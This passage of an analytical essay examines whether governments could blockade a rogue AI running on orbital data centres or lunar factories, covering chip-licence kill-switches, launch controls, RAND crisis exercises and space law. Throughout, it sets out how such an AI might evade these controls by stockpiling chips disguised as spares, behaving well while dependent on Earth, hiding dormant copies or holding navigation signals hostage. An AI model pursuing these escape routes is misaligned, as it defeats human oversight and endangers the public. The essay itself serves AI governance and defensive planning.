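Control centres matter little because some emergencies leave no time to consult them. If cooling fails, a 5-kilowatt cartridge in Turyshev's design warms by about 0.4 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute, so equipment on board has to cut the power by itself. Turyshev also wants the data centre to survive for days without its main link to the ground. So features that protect an ordinary data centre from accidents would help an AI's outpost survive isolation.

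Collision warnings are harder to do without. SpaceX's satellites make more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 each, according to Forethought. These manoeuvres depend on tracking data from the ground. Suppose that ignoring a warning carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. A satellite that ignored 40 warnings a year would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of being hit that year. A fleet of 1,000 would suffer a collision about every two and a half years, and a fleet of a million would suffer 400 a year. Governments might keep sending warnings to the AI during a blockade, since debris from collisions would endanger everyone's satellites.

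An AI could write most of its own software fixes, but training a successor in orbit would be difficult. Forethought puts today's laser links between satellites at 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far too slow for training a leading model across many satellites. It therefore expects orbital data centres mainly to run finished models. NSDPI expects training and other long jobs to come before live services because they can tolerate delays, but that doesn't solve the shortage of capacity between satellites. Google hopes to reach 1 to 2 terabits per second by flying satellites very close together. Unless something like that works, an isolated AI would have to rely largely on the models it already had, particularly if jamming kept it from receiving new ones.

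### Controls built in before launch

A blockade would work much faster if the satellites needed something from Earth every few weeks. Builders could build in such a need, or at least make sure people kept some control over the hardware.

Turyshev proposes three separate networks, one each for customers' work, maintenance and spacecraft safety. Customers' software has no route to the thrusters, high-voltage switches, coolant valves, robots or main encryption keys. The safety network has its own slow command link and a recovery copy of the software that nobody can alter. Two people or two organisations must agree before anyone can bring a satellite down, cut power widely, replace the main keys or change the software of a whole cluster.

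These barriers were designed to handle faults and intruders, but they should also hold back an AI that runs only as a customer's program. They would do less against an AI that the operator had already put in charge of the fleet, because it would already be inside them. Requiring two approvals would stop an AI that had captured one control centre from replacing the keys, but it would also slow down people trying to cut the power in an emergency. Builders could require two approvals to change the keys and only one to switch off the chips, but then a thief with one stolen approval could shut down a lawful fleet. Signed updates and protected recovery software are familiar techniques, but Turyshev's complete system is still only a design.

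SpaceX plans to send nearly all traffic by laser, including through Starlink. Radio would serve only as a backup, for short periods when a satellite's laser links needed repair. If an AI had taken over the lasers, the owners would want a radio receiver that was always on and connected directly to an emergency reset.

Some researchers in AI governance have proposed chips that stop working without a renewed licence. A licensing office on Earth would sign a short message allowing a particular chip to do a set amount of work. The chip would check the signature, count its operations and stop at the limit. Counting operations avoids the need for a clock, which an AI might turn back. Nobody could forge a licence without the office's secret key, so an outpost could not make its own licences even if it learned to make spare parts.

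If each licence lasted about 30 days and the chips renewed theirs at different times, half the chips would stop within 15 days of the last renewal and all of them within 30. Ordinary failures would take more than seven years to stop half the chips. Jamming would have the same effect as refusing to renew the licences, as with Galaxy 15's 21-day timer. Unlike that timer, a check inside each chip could still work after an AI had seized the flight computer.

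For orbital data centres this remains a proposal, and it has several weaknesses:

- The office would go on renewing licences until someone noticed that the AI had gone rogue, and the AI could use that time to try to steal the key or save up unused licences.
- A flaw in the chip's own check could let the AI bypass it. Tampering with the hardware would be harder in orbit than in a laboratory on Earth, at least until the AI had suitable robots.
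- An enemy could stop a country's lawful satellites by jamming them for a month. Armed forces would be reluctant to depend on such chips, and foreign customers might not trust another government with the key.

A longer licence reduces the danger from jamming and accidents but gives a rogue AI more time.

A cruder control is to keep satellites low enough to fall soon after their propellant runs out. In February 2022 a moderate solar storm brought down 38 of 49 new Starlink satellites that were still at 210 kilometres. SpaceX plans to release its computing satellites at a low altitude so that faulty ones do not reach higher orbits. It typically checks its Starlink satellites for one to three days before they climb for about 15 to 17 days. A regulator could ask for longer checks or a lower working height. The operator would then have to supply more propellant or replace its satellites more often,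 making orbital computing less profitable.

The American companies all need the FCC's permission to use radio frequencies, so the US government could require such controls. But the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith, and it might take the same view of emergency shutdown circuits. Congress might then have to pass a law. The first Starmind satellite does not have to fly until 2033, although Musk hopes to move much faster.

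### Harder to shut down or easier to disable

Writers disagree about whether moving AI into orbit puts it beyond reach or leaves it exposed, but both can be true, because a court order may be hard to enforce against a satellite that a missile could easily hit. National Law Review stresses that nobody can visit an orbital data centre to check that it obeys the rules, and that the data centre passes over many jurisdictions in each orbit. It is also unclear who authorised the AI's decisions and who is liable for them. Forethought concludes that data in orbit would be harder to steal but that the satellites would be unusually easy to observe and destroy. These arguments concern ordinary operators, thieves and hostile states.

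How long a rogue AI lasts in orbit depends largely on whether people know which satellites it occupies. It would have few possible hosts there, all easy to track, whereas on Earth it could hide among millions of servers. SpaceX publishes the positions of its satellites about every hour. But a position does not reveal which of a thousand identical satellites is running the AI, and the AI could move between them by laser link. To stop it, people might have to disable the whole fleet, including satellites doing lawful work for customers in many countries. The Lowy Institute warns that states could mistake an attack on an orbital data centre for part of a wider campaign against their space systems.

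An AI is probably easier to disable in orbit than on Earth if it runs on a small, known group of satellites and their owner cooperates. It could be harder to disable if it is spread through a large commercial fleet. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a satellite only a few million. It thinks the owner of a large fleet would have the advantage because the owner could launch replacements in batches. A blockade would remove that advantage by stopping launches, so the AI could not replace satellites that people disabled with missiles or software attacks.

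## Lunar factory studies and the end of dependence on imports

Unlike computing satellites, a factory on the Moon might make its own replacements, and could then grow without Earth. Nobody has built one, so estimates of when that could happen come from design studies. In two of the best-known studies, the 1980 design includes equipment for making electronics from the start, while the 2013 design imports chips from Earth until a late stage. Chips are light, so an AI could send up years' worth of them before anyone started a blockade.

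### NASA's 100-tonne seed

In the summer of 1980 a team at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would copy itself using lunar soil. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would land on the Moon and rely on local materials. Robots would melt soil into a paved floor and dig up more soil around the edge. Machines under a roof of solar cells would extract metals with acid, cast them into parts and assemble the parts into new machines. The first factory would be 120 metres across.

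The 100 tonnes is a round number. The team's estimates for the separate parts of the factory add up to anything from 63 to 146 tonnes, with a power demand of between 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts. The one-year copying time was also an assumption, and the team sized the machinery to fit it. After a year of setting up, the number of factories N would double every working year:

    N = 2^(T − 1)

Here T is the number of working years since landing. After ten working years there would be 512 factories, with a total mass of 51,200 tonnes. But in the growth table in *Feasibility*, the study's engineering section, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because most of the Moon is dark half the time. The number of factories would therefore double every two calendar years and reach 512 after 20.

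The team assumed an average part of 100 grams, so one factory would contain about a million. A casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds to make them all in a year. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, a full list of parts would have taken tens of thousands of hours to compile, so the team worked from a general list of bolts, shafts, springs and other common parts. They argued that four basic processes could make most of these. Their argument makes the design plausible but does not prove that the factory could make every part it needed.

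### What closure measures

An outpost's closure is the share of its new mass that it does not have to import. The 1980 team called the imports "vitamin parts" because a factory would need them only in small amounts. It cited earlier studies that found closure of 90 to 96 per cent to be achievable. Those studies were about space factories that make other products, so the range is not an estimate for NASA's self-copying design.

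The team did calculate closure for raw materials. For each chemical element, it worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of machinery:

    R = O / (E × I)

The soil needed to supply an element for each kilogram of machinery is the element's share of the machinery, divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction the factory recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. Iron makes up 13 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a machine that is 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms.

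Extracting rare elements is therefore most of the work. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team's design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Either factory could reach 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms of soil or less. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests landing asteroids gently on the Moon to supply missing elements, but a young outpost could hardly do that.

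Parts raise a separate difficulty, because each new kind of part may require a new machine, which has parts of its own. If each part on the list adds k new ones on average, a list that starts with N₀ parts grows to

    N₀ / (1 − k)

The list doubles if k is 0.5 and grows tenfold if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't achieve full closure. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery (2016) therefore considers standard parts essential.

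The 1980 team also counted information as an import if people on Earth had to direct the work. This requirement has changed the most since then. The team put the full description of the factory at 272 gigabits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. An AI on board could also direct the work. If the AI ran on Earth, jamming could still cut the factory off from it.

### A start with 12 tonnes

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in 2013) proposed a much smaller start. People would land a set of machines that could not copy itself. This set would build a larger but cruder one, which would build a better one, and so on for six generations. The first set would weigh 7.7 tonnes and include five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots,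 which people on Earth would operate at first.

In the slow version of the model, people land 12 tonnes over about 20 years and end with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. In the fast version, they land 41 tonnes and the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), landing one tonne near a lunar pole requires launching about four into low Earth orbit. The slow version would need 48 tonnes in orbit, about a tenth of what rockets other than SpaceX's carried in 2025.

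The results depend heavily on the speed of the printers. Metzger and colleagues assumed that each printer would print 0.5 kilograms an hour, while commercial printers at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15. They found that at those slower speeds, one generation could need as long as ten years to build the next. They expected casting to solve this, with the printers making only the moulds.

In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) recalculated how much the first set could make. With the original assumptions, it produces 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. Output fell to 2.24 tonnes when he assumed that printers work at 0.1 kilograms an hour, power is available 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, and one part in five fails inspection. The second set would weigh roughly 19 tonnes, because machines made from poor metal are heavier. Building it would take about nine months at the higher rate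 and more than eight years at the lower one.

### How far a stockpile goes

Suppose an outpost has a stock V of imported parts when a blockade begins. If it must import a share m of all new mass, the stock supports growth of

    V / m

If 4 per cent of the mass of new machinery must be imported, a four-tonne stock of imports is enough for 100 tonnes, which would double NASA's seed once. If better closure cut that share to 0.1 per cent, the same stock would be enough for 4,000 tonnes, and the seed could double more than five times.

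The model by Metzger and colleagues gives an idea of how m might fall. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5 per cent. If that share stays the same and electronics are the only import, their targets for local manufacture give these results:

| Generation | Electronics made on the Moon | Imported share of new mass | Growth from a 4-tonne stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 5% | 80 tonnes |
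| Third | 90% | 0.5% | 800 tonnes |
| Fourth | 95% | 0.25% | 1,600 tonnes |
| Fifth | 99% | 0.05% | 8,000 tonnes |
| Sixth | 100% | None | No limit from imports |

Early lunar plants may do much worse. Turyshev describes a human settlement's pilot plant, which would make 100 tonnes of goods a year. Once running, it would still need about 16 tonnes of imports a year, mostly feedstock and other supplies. If imports had to equal 16 per cent of output, four tonnes of stock would support only 25 tonnes of output.

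Growth is also not the only use of the stock, because imported parts already at work will fail. If a fraction f of them fails each year while the factory grows at a continuous rate g, the stock supports growth of only

    V / (m × (1 + f/g))

If f is 9 per cent a year, the rate of chip failures assumed for satellites, and m is 4 per cent, a factory that doubles every two years can grow by 79 tonnes using four tonnes of stock. A factory that doubles every ten years can grow by only 43 tonnes, because it uses more of the stock for repairs.

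The AI could also stop expanding the factory. A 100-tonne factory with four tonnes of imported parts in use would then need only 0.36 tonnes of replacements a year, so a four-tonne stock would last about 11 years. During that time, the AI could use much of the factory to work out how to make the parts it had been importing. A single lander could carry the whole stock, and payload inspectors might think it was just a generous supply of spares.

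### Missing parts and shared faults

These sums treat every kilogram of imports as interchangeable, but a tonne of spare motor controllers doesn't help a factory that has run out of pressure sensors. Turyshev points out that a factory that makes 99 per cent of its own mass can still depend completely on the last 1 per cent.

He also shows how to size a stock of one type of part. Twenty units with a mean life of 30 years will have an average of 3.3 failures in five years, and eight spares give a better than 99 per cent chance of having enough. But if the factory imports 500 types of part and keeps eight spares of each, the chance that none runs out in five years is only about 2.5 per cent. With 13 spares of each, it rises to 99.5 per cent. An AI could therefore protect itself against random failures by sending about 60 per cent more spares, which would add little mass if the parts are light.

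More spares would not protect the outpost against a fault that every copy shares. If lunar dust gets past one seal, it will get past every seal of the same design. Engineers on Earth would normally redesign the seal and send a new one. A blockaded AI would have to make a new seal or modify the ones it had, so it would benefit from stocking several designs and some raw materials.

Parts can also deteriorate in storage. Rubber hardens, lubricants dry out and batteries lose capacity even when unused. Chips should keep better if they are switched off, cool and buried under soil that blocks radiation. If the AI needs 100 kilograms of processors to run and 9 per cent fail each year, it would use up 9 kilograms a year. A tonne of spares would then last more than a century if none deteriorated in storage. Slow ageing would probably shorten that, but chips would still be among the easiest things to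 stockpile.

A recent Bulgarian design shows that an outpost can appear to have high closure and still be fragile. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* summarises work by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov, who simulated a base that starts with a 1.5-tonne lander. A central hub holds a small reactor, the processors and the precision tools, and builds simple 15-kilogram robots. In the best case, local materials would make up 95 per cent of each robot's mass, and four tonnes of imported parts would be enough for about 5,300 robots.

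However, the hub cannot make another hub, and the base would stop if the hub's power controls or main manufacturing system failed. The simulation also had bottlenecks other than chips. With 30 kilowatts of electricity or less, the base built no robots in its first 30 days. Batteries needed potassium, and the process yielded only 0.15 kilograms of it a day. In one run, Yordanov and Sotirov made motors fail faster and disabled the rover that rescues broken robots. The base built six robots but eventually had no working robots.

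### Making chips on the Moon

A stockpile of chips gives an outpost time, but to grow without limit it must learn to make its own. In the 2013 model, the third generation builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment for dust-free laboratories. The fourth builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, but these still contain chips from Earth. Only the fifth generation makes chips on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues also calculated that if chips were never made there, the mass of imported chips would rise exponentially with the industry and become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

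The lunar factory studies proposed making chips cruder than Earth's. The 1980 study was more optimistic about the chipmaking equipment, estimating its mass at 3 tonnes in one passage and 7 in another. A single lithography machine for today's most advanced chips weighs more than 100 tonnes, and a chip factory also needs many other machines and extremely pure chemicals. Older kinds of chip need much simpler tools, so the low estimates are less absurd for the chips in a factory's motor controllers than for the processors that run an AI.

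*Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that making transistors on the Moon is not feasible. It proposes vacuum tubes instead, the much larger switches used in early computers, because the Moon has suitable materials. Circuits built from them might control a digger but could not replace an AI processor, which contains tens of billions of transistors.

An outpost could therefore become independent in two steps. It might first make its own metal, motors and crude controllers, which would let the factory keep growing. Until it could also make processors, the AI would depend on imported ones, and its computing power could not grow beyond what the stock allowed. A blockade that came too late to stop the factory might therefore still limit the AI's computing power for decades.

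Researchers have begun work on simpler electronics. 3D Printing Industry's *Researchers Turn Lunar Soil into Moon-Made Electronics* describes conductive inks and powders made from simulated lunar soil. These could replace some imported wiring and circuit boards, but boards are the heavier and easier part of the electronics to replace.

### What lunar processing can do today

Sceptics can point to the small scale of every test so far. In late 2024 NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the company Lunar Resources melted 25 kilograms of simulated soil in a vacuum and passed a current through it to release oxygen. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production* reports an average of 0.07 kilograms an hour over nine hours. That is about 0.6 kilograms, or roughly 6 per cent of the oxygen in the soil. NASA's 1980 factory would have to process about 12 tonnes of soil a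 day, which would take some 185 reactors of this size running continuously.

Blue Origin, the American rocket company, is working on a more complete system, Blue Alchemist. *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* lists its intended products as oxygen, metals, glass, solar cells and the wire to connect them. According to SatNews (2025), the system passed its critical design review in September 2025, and the company planned to test it without human control in a simulated lunar environment in 2026. Solar cells would matter most to a blockaded outpost, since their total mass is large and they wear out.

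Several groups have produced aluminium. *Extraction of Aluminum from Lunar Regolith Through Molten Salt Electrolysis* (Ortega and colleagues, 2025) describes making lumps of metal that were more than 85 per cent aluminium from a mineral common in the lunar highlands. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports a laboratory process that turns simulated highland soil into aluminium wire for 3D printers. Neither result shows that a machine made from such metal would last for years on the Moon.

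Small changes in conditions can also spoil a part. Researchers at Ohio State University used a laser to print with simulated soil and found that the product's strength depended on the atmosphere and the surface it was printed on, according to Nanowerk (2026). A lunar factory would have to find and correct thousands of such effects, in processes that have so far run only on Earth.

The 1980 team proposed four tests for judging progress. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy assembles another. In the second, the robot also makes other products. In the third, it receives only metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, only raw soil. The team had in mind a two-decade development effort. More than four decades later, nobody has built a system that passes the fourth test, even on Earth, where power, repairs and expert help are easy to get.

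Turyshev considers pilot plants for lunar or Martian resources a realistic goal for the next 10 to 20 years. He expects an industry that can renew most of its own equipment to take several decades more. He is writing about human settlements, which also need food, medicine and air, but his doubts about precision parts apply equally to robots. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, is more hopeful about machines but still estimates several decades to a century, even with much better robots and planning.

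### The race between depletion and closure

Once a blockade starts, the stock shrinks while closure improves. The outcome depends on which changes faster. Suppose a 100-tonne factory doubles every two years, imports 4 per cent of its new mass at first and has four tonnes in stock. Ignoring failures, the stock lasts as follows:

| Imported share halves every | Stock lasts |
|---|---|
| Never | 2 years |
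| 4 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | Indefinitely |

If the imported share falls at the same rate as the factory grows, the factory uses the same mass of imports every year. If the share falls faster, the factory needs less each year, and a limited stock can last forever. The AI can make its stock last by cutting the imported share faster or by growing the factory more slowly.

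In the fast version of the 2013 model, the industry grows faster than its ability to make its own parts improves, so it needs 41 tonnes from Earth. In the slow version, the factory stays near 100 tonnes until it can make the missing parts, and it needs only 12 tonnes from Earth. The first set of equipment accounts for 7.7 of those 12 tonnes, which leaves about 4.3 tonnes for later deliveries. If the model is right and an AI landed those parts at the start, the factory would need no further deliveries that a blockade of the Moon could stop.

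That condition is demanding. The model assumes that all six generations work, and it specifies imports by mass instead of listing every part. Sending everything at the start also means choosing electronics for machines that will not be built for another 15 years. An AI could reduce the risk of choosing wrongly by sending general-purpose chips and programming them later, but it would still have to guess which sensors, bearings and chemicals its future processes would need.

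### How faster engineering shortens the exposure window

The exposure window closes when R, the time the outpost would need under blockade to start making a missing item, falls to E, the time its stock would last. AI can shorten R, though not without limit. Let W be the years of design and analysis, s the factor by which AI speeds them up, and B the years of building and testing that remain:

    R = B + W / s

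Suppose development at a human pace would take 30 years from landing, of which ten are building and testing. If AI does the other 20 years of work ten times faster, the total falls to 12. A hundredfold speed-up brings it only to 10.2. If the outpost keeps a full stock from the start and R falls by a year for each year that passes, the exposure window has these lengths:

| Pace of engineering | Stock for 5 years | Stock for 11 years |
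|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 25 years | 19 years |
| Ten times faster | 7 years | 1 year |

The inputs are invented, but fast engineering and a large stock together should still shorten the window far more than either does alone. If the AI could also cut B to five years by running hundreds of tests at once in vacuum chambers on Earth before launch, R would start at seven. An outpost with stock for 11 years would then have no exposure window.

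The sceptics' long timescales are most convincing for B. Nobody can know how long a furnace lasts until it has had time to wear out, and a more intelligent designer does not make a 3D printer work faster. Their estimates of W are weaker evidence because they come from the experience of human teams with limited budgets. For a newly landed outpost, a window of years still seems more likely than one of months, because the outpost would have to get its first generation of machines working before it could make anything.

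Governments could try to keep the window open by capping the stock of chips and precision parts at any lunar factory, which would keep E short, and by banning the landing of lithography tools, which would keep R long. The cap would burden lawful operators, who want large reserves for the same reasons that the space station does. Neither rule would help if inspectors checked only total mass, because a dangerous stock of chips might weigh less than a single excavator.

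Such rules would have to apply before anyone knew that an AI had gone rogue. Potapov argues that an AI hoping to become independent in space has good reason to cooperate while it depends on Earth, because an early conflict would cut off the parts it most needs. He sees this as a chance for a longer period of peaceful oversight. But it also makes a blockade less useful, because the AI would have the strongest motive to behave well during exactly the years when cutting off its supplies would work.

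## RAND's exercises on responding to a rogue AI

Governments would probably have to decide on a blockade with little evidence, because an AI that still needed Earth would have good reason to behave well. They would also have to act together and maintain the blockade for years. RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might handle the first days of a rogue AI crisis. Its exercises are about an AI on Earth, but the players faced difficulties that would also arise with an outpost in space.

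### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups of 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

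The players first learned of a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories. They did not communicate, so their goals were unknown.

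All four groups wanted to disconnect infected machines and vulnerable infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do so. Officials did not know which machines were most at risk, and they would need help from the companies that owned the machines, some of which were foreign. Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack, but they were unsure how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communication networks needed to organise a response.

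Before the players knew who the attacker was, they favoured incompatible responses, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If the attacker was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

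The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever the attacker was. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

A group of satellites that stopped following its owner's commands would raise the same question. The cause could be a fault, as with Galaxy 15, or foreign hackers, or a rogue AI. Whatever the cause, the owner could change the command keys of its other satellites and secure its antennas. Governments could track the silent satellites by radar and hold the next cargo for a few days while inspectors compared its software with an approved copy.

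Smith and colleagues recorded what the players wanted to do, which is weak evidence of what would work. The players also learned the attacker's identity after a week, whereas Western governments took 75 days to publicly blame Russia for the Viasat hack. RAND has continued this work, and its centre for studying artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at any intellectual task) has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

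### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread worldwide

In November 2025 RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* by Michael Vermeer, who also co-wrote the report on the exercises. The paper is about what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread across the world. Vermeer examined an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet and specialised AI tools, and found none of them reliable.

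A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At full strength the pulse puts about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, but a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, with pauses in between for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could wreck the power and communications that people needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

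Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard to do. Vermeer considered three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of those networks are outside the United States.
- **Disabling the domain name system**, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
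- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,500 exchanges where networks connect and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but many other routes would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied and organise the work without the internet.

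The AI tools were the most promising but also the most speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. To succeed, it might need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it too. But it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could.

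### How much of this applies to an outpost

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He thought that where authorities could identify specific targets, such measures would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. An outpost in space is a specific target once people know which machines belong to it, so isolating it has more in common with the local measures than with the global ones. Some of his objections therefore carry over better than others:

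| Objection to the global options | Does it apply to isolating an outpost? |
|---|---|
| There are too many routes to cut | Less to a lunar outpost that needs large antennas; more to satellites with laser links to commercial networks |
| People could suffer more than the AI | Only if the outpost shares its network or rockets with many lawful users |
| One country does not control enough of the equipment | Yes, especially for launches |
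| Other states could mistake it for an attack | Yes |
| It contains the AI without removing it | Yes, if the AI runs on board |
| A capable AI could find a way round it | Yes, but an outpost has fewer ways round |

The electromagnetic pulse would be even less useful in space. It would be destructive, and radiation from the explosion could ruin other countries' satellites, as happened after an American nuclear test in 1962.

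Hunting programs might have a larger advantage against an outpost than on Earth, because a few satellites have far less computing power than Earth's data centres. But people would first have to get a program past the outpost's defences. If they then jammed the link, they could no longer correct or recall it.

### Copies and helpers on Earth

A blockade of the outpost would be much less effective if the AI also had copies on Earth. A copy could rent antennas through one company and buy launches through another. It could pay people to oppose the blockade, or persuade a government that the accusations against the AI were false. It could also warn the outpost that it was about to be cut off.

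*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes it. A contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when people relaxed the restrictions. Governments that lifted a blockade too early would then face the same threat again, from an AI that had learned how they responded.

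If investigators had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 50 copies of the AI, independently, they would have only an 8 per cent chance of finding them all. A blockade might therefore have to last long after the search appeared to be over. An outpost with the AI on board could also send a new copy to Earth, so anyone who monitored its transmissions would need to keep the receiving computers off other networks.

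It would be best for governments to cut the link and search Earth for copies of the AI at the same time, though this takes more preparation and lets more people into the secret. If they cut the link first, the copies on Earth would know that people had discovered the AI. If they searched Earth first, the outpost could use the time to change its keys and bring in more supplies.

Gruetzemacher also recommends escalating gradually against an AI that deliberately resists control, but using automatic circuit breakers when people lose control by accident, for example because many systems are interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. For satellites, a circuit breaker could be a timer or expiring licence built in before launch. It would also help against a hostile AI that had not found a way to disable it, because it would take effect before governments had agreed on what was happening.

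### Services the AI could hold hostage

An AI that controlled satellites could disrupt services on Earth and offer to stop if governments lifted the blockade. Spoofing navigation and time signals is one of the most damaging possibilities in the 2026 essay on AI takeover through space. Many mobile phone networks rely on GPS to keep their base stations synchronised to within a few millionths of a second. GPS interference already affects more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly as a side effect of wars, and some airports have removed the ground beacons that pilots could use instead.

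The essay concludes that such an AI could easily cause disruption and might coerce some governments, but would struggle to gain lasting control. Most of the disruption would be temporary, because backups could take over within hours to weeks. Large financial institutions, for example, already have their own atomic clocks, although it is unclear how well the networks behind cash machines and card payments could cope.

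This timing favours a government that can endure the first weeks. A blockade might have to last for years, but the AI's threats to navigation and communications would be much weaker once backups were working. Governments could prepare by keeping ground beacons and independent clocks in service. Gruetzemacher argues that this makes leaders more willing to authorise drastic containment, and that it may deter an AI by making a takeover harder to plan.

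Other threats would remain effective for longer. An AI with a large fleet could threaten to crash its satellites into other people's. Debris from a collision at 800 kilometres can stay in orbit for a century or more. Carrying out the threat would endanger the AI's own satellites at that height, but not an outpost on the Moon. An AI with robots or human helpers on Earth could also attack power stations or hospitals, and backup clocks would not protect against that.

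### How a blockade would look to a rival

Other states could easily mistake a blockade for preparation for war. To jam an uplink to the Moon, a government might point several of its most powerful transmitters at the sky and refuse to explain why. It might also ground rockets, take over antennas and follow another country's satellites. A rival that did not believe there was a rogue AI would think the government was practising how to cut off an enemy in space.

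Governments might have little time to clear up such a misunderstanding. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The experts' proposals include human control over major cyber attacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

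The US and China have since taken a step in that direction, agreeing in September 2026 to hold regular talks on advanced AI, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

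Players in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China that was in place before a crisis began. The new channel could serve that purpose. Before jamming an outpost, the United States could tell China which frequencies it would jam, where it would point the transmitters and when it would stop. China could then use its own receivers to check that the jamming matched this description.

But the agreement does not oblige either country to join a blockade. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) stresses that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. She compares it to the voluntary measures the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert,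 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A country whose own laboratory had lost control of an AI might also hesitate to use the channel, because it would be admitting the failure to its main rival. The rival might suspect that the warning was a trick to get it to ground its rockets. The AI could send false alerts, so officials would need a way to confirm messages without using networks it might have compromised.

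### The law on jamming and blockade

Whether a blockade is legal depends mostly on whose satellites and rockets it affects. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, and that state's consent would remove most of the legal difficulty. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise those companies continuously. A state that refused to act against a rogue AI on its own company's satellites could therefore breach the treaty.

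Without the state's consent, jamming is much harder to justify. Article IX requires states to consult before any activity they expect to cause harmful interference with others' peaceful use of space. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use, forbids stations to cause harmful interference to other members' services. Members keep their freedom over military radio installations, but even these must avoid harmful interference as far as possible. Governments have more freedom with antennas on their own soil, because the constitution lets members suspend international telecommunication services if they notify the others.

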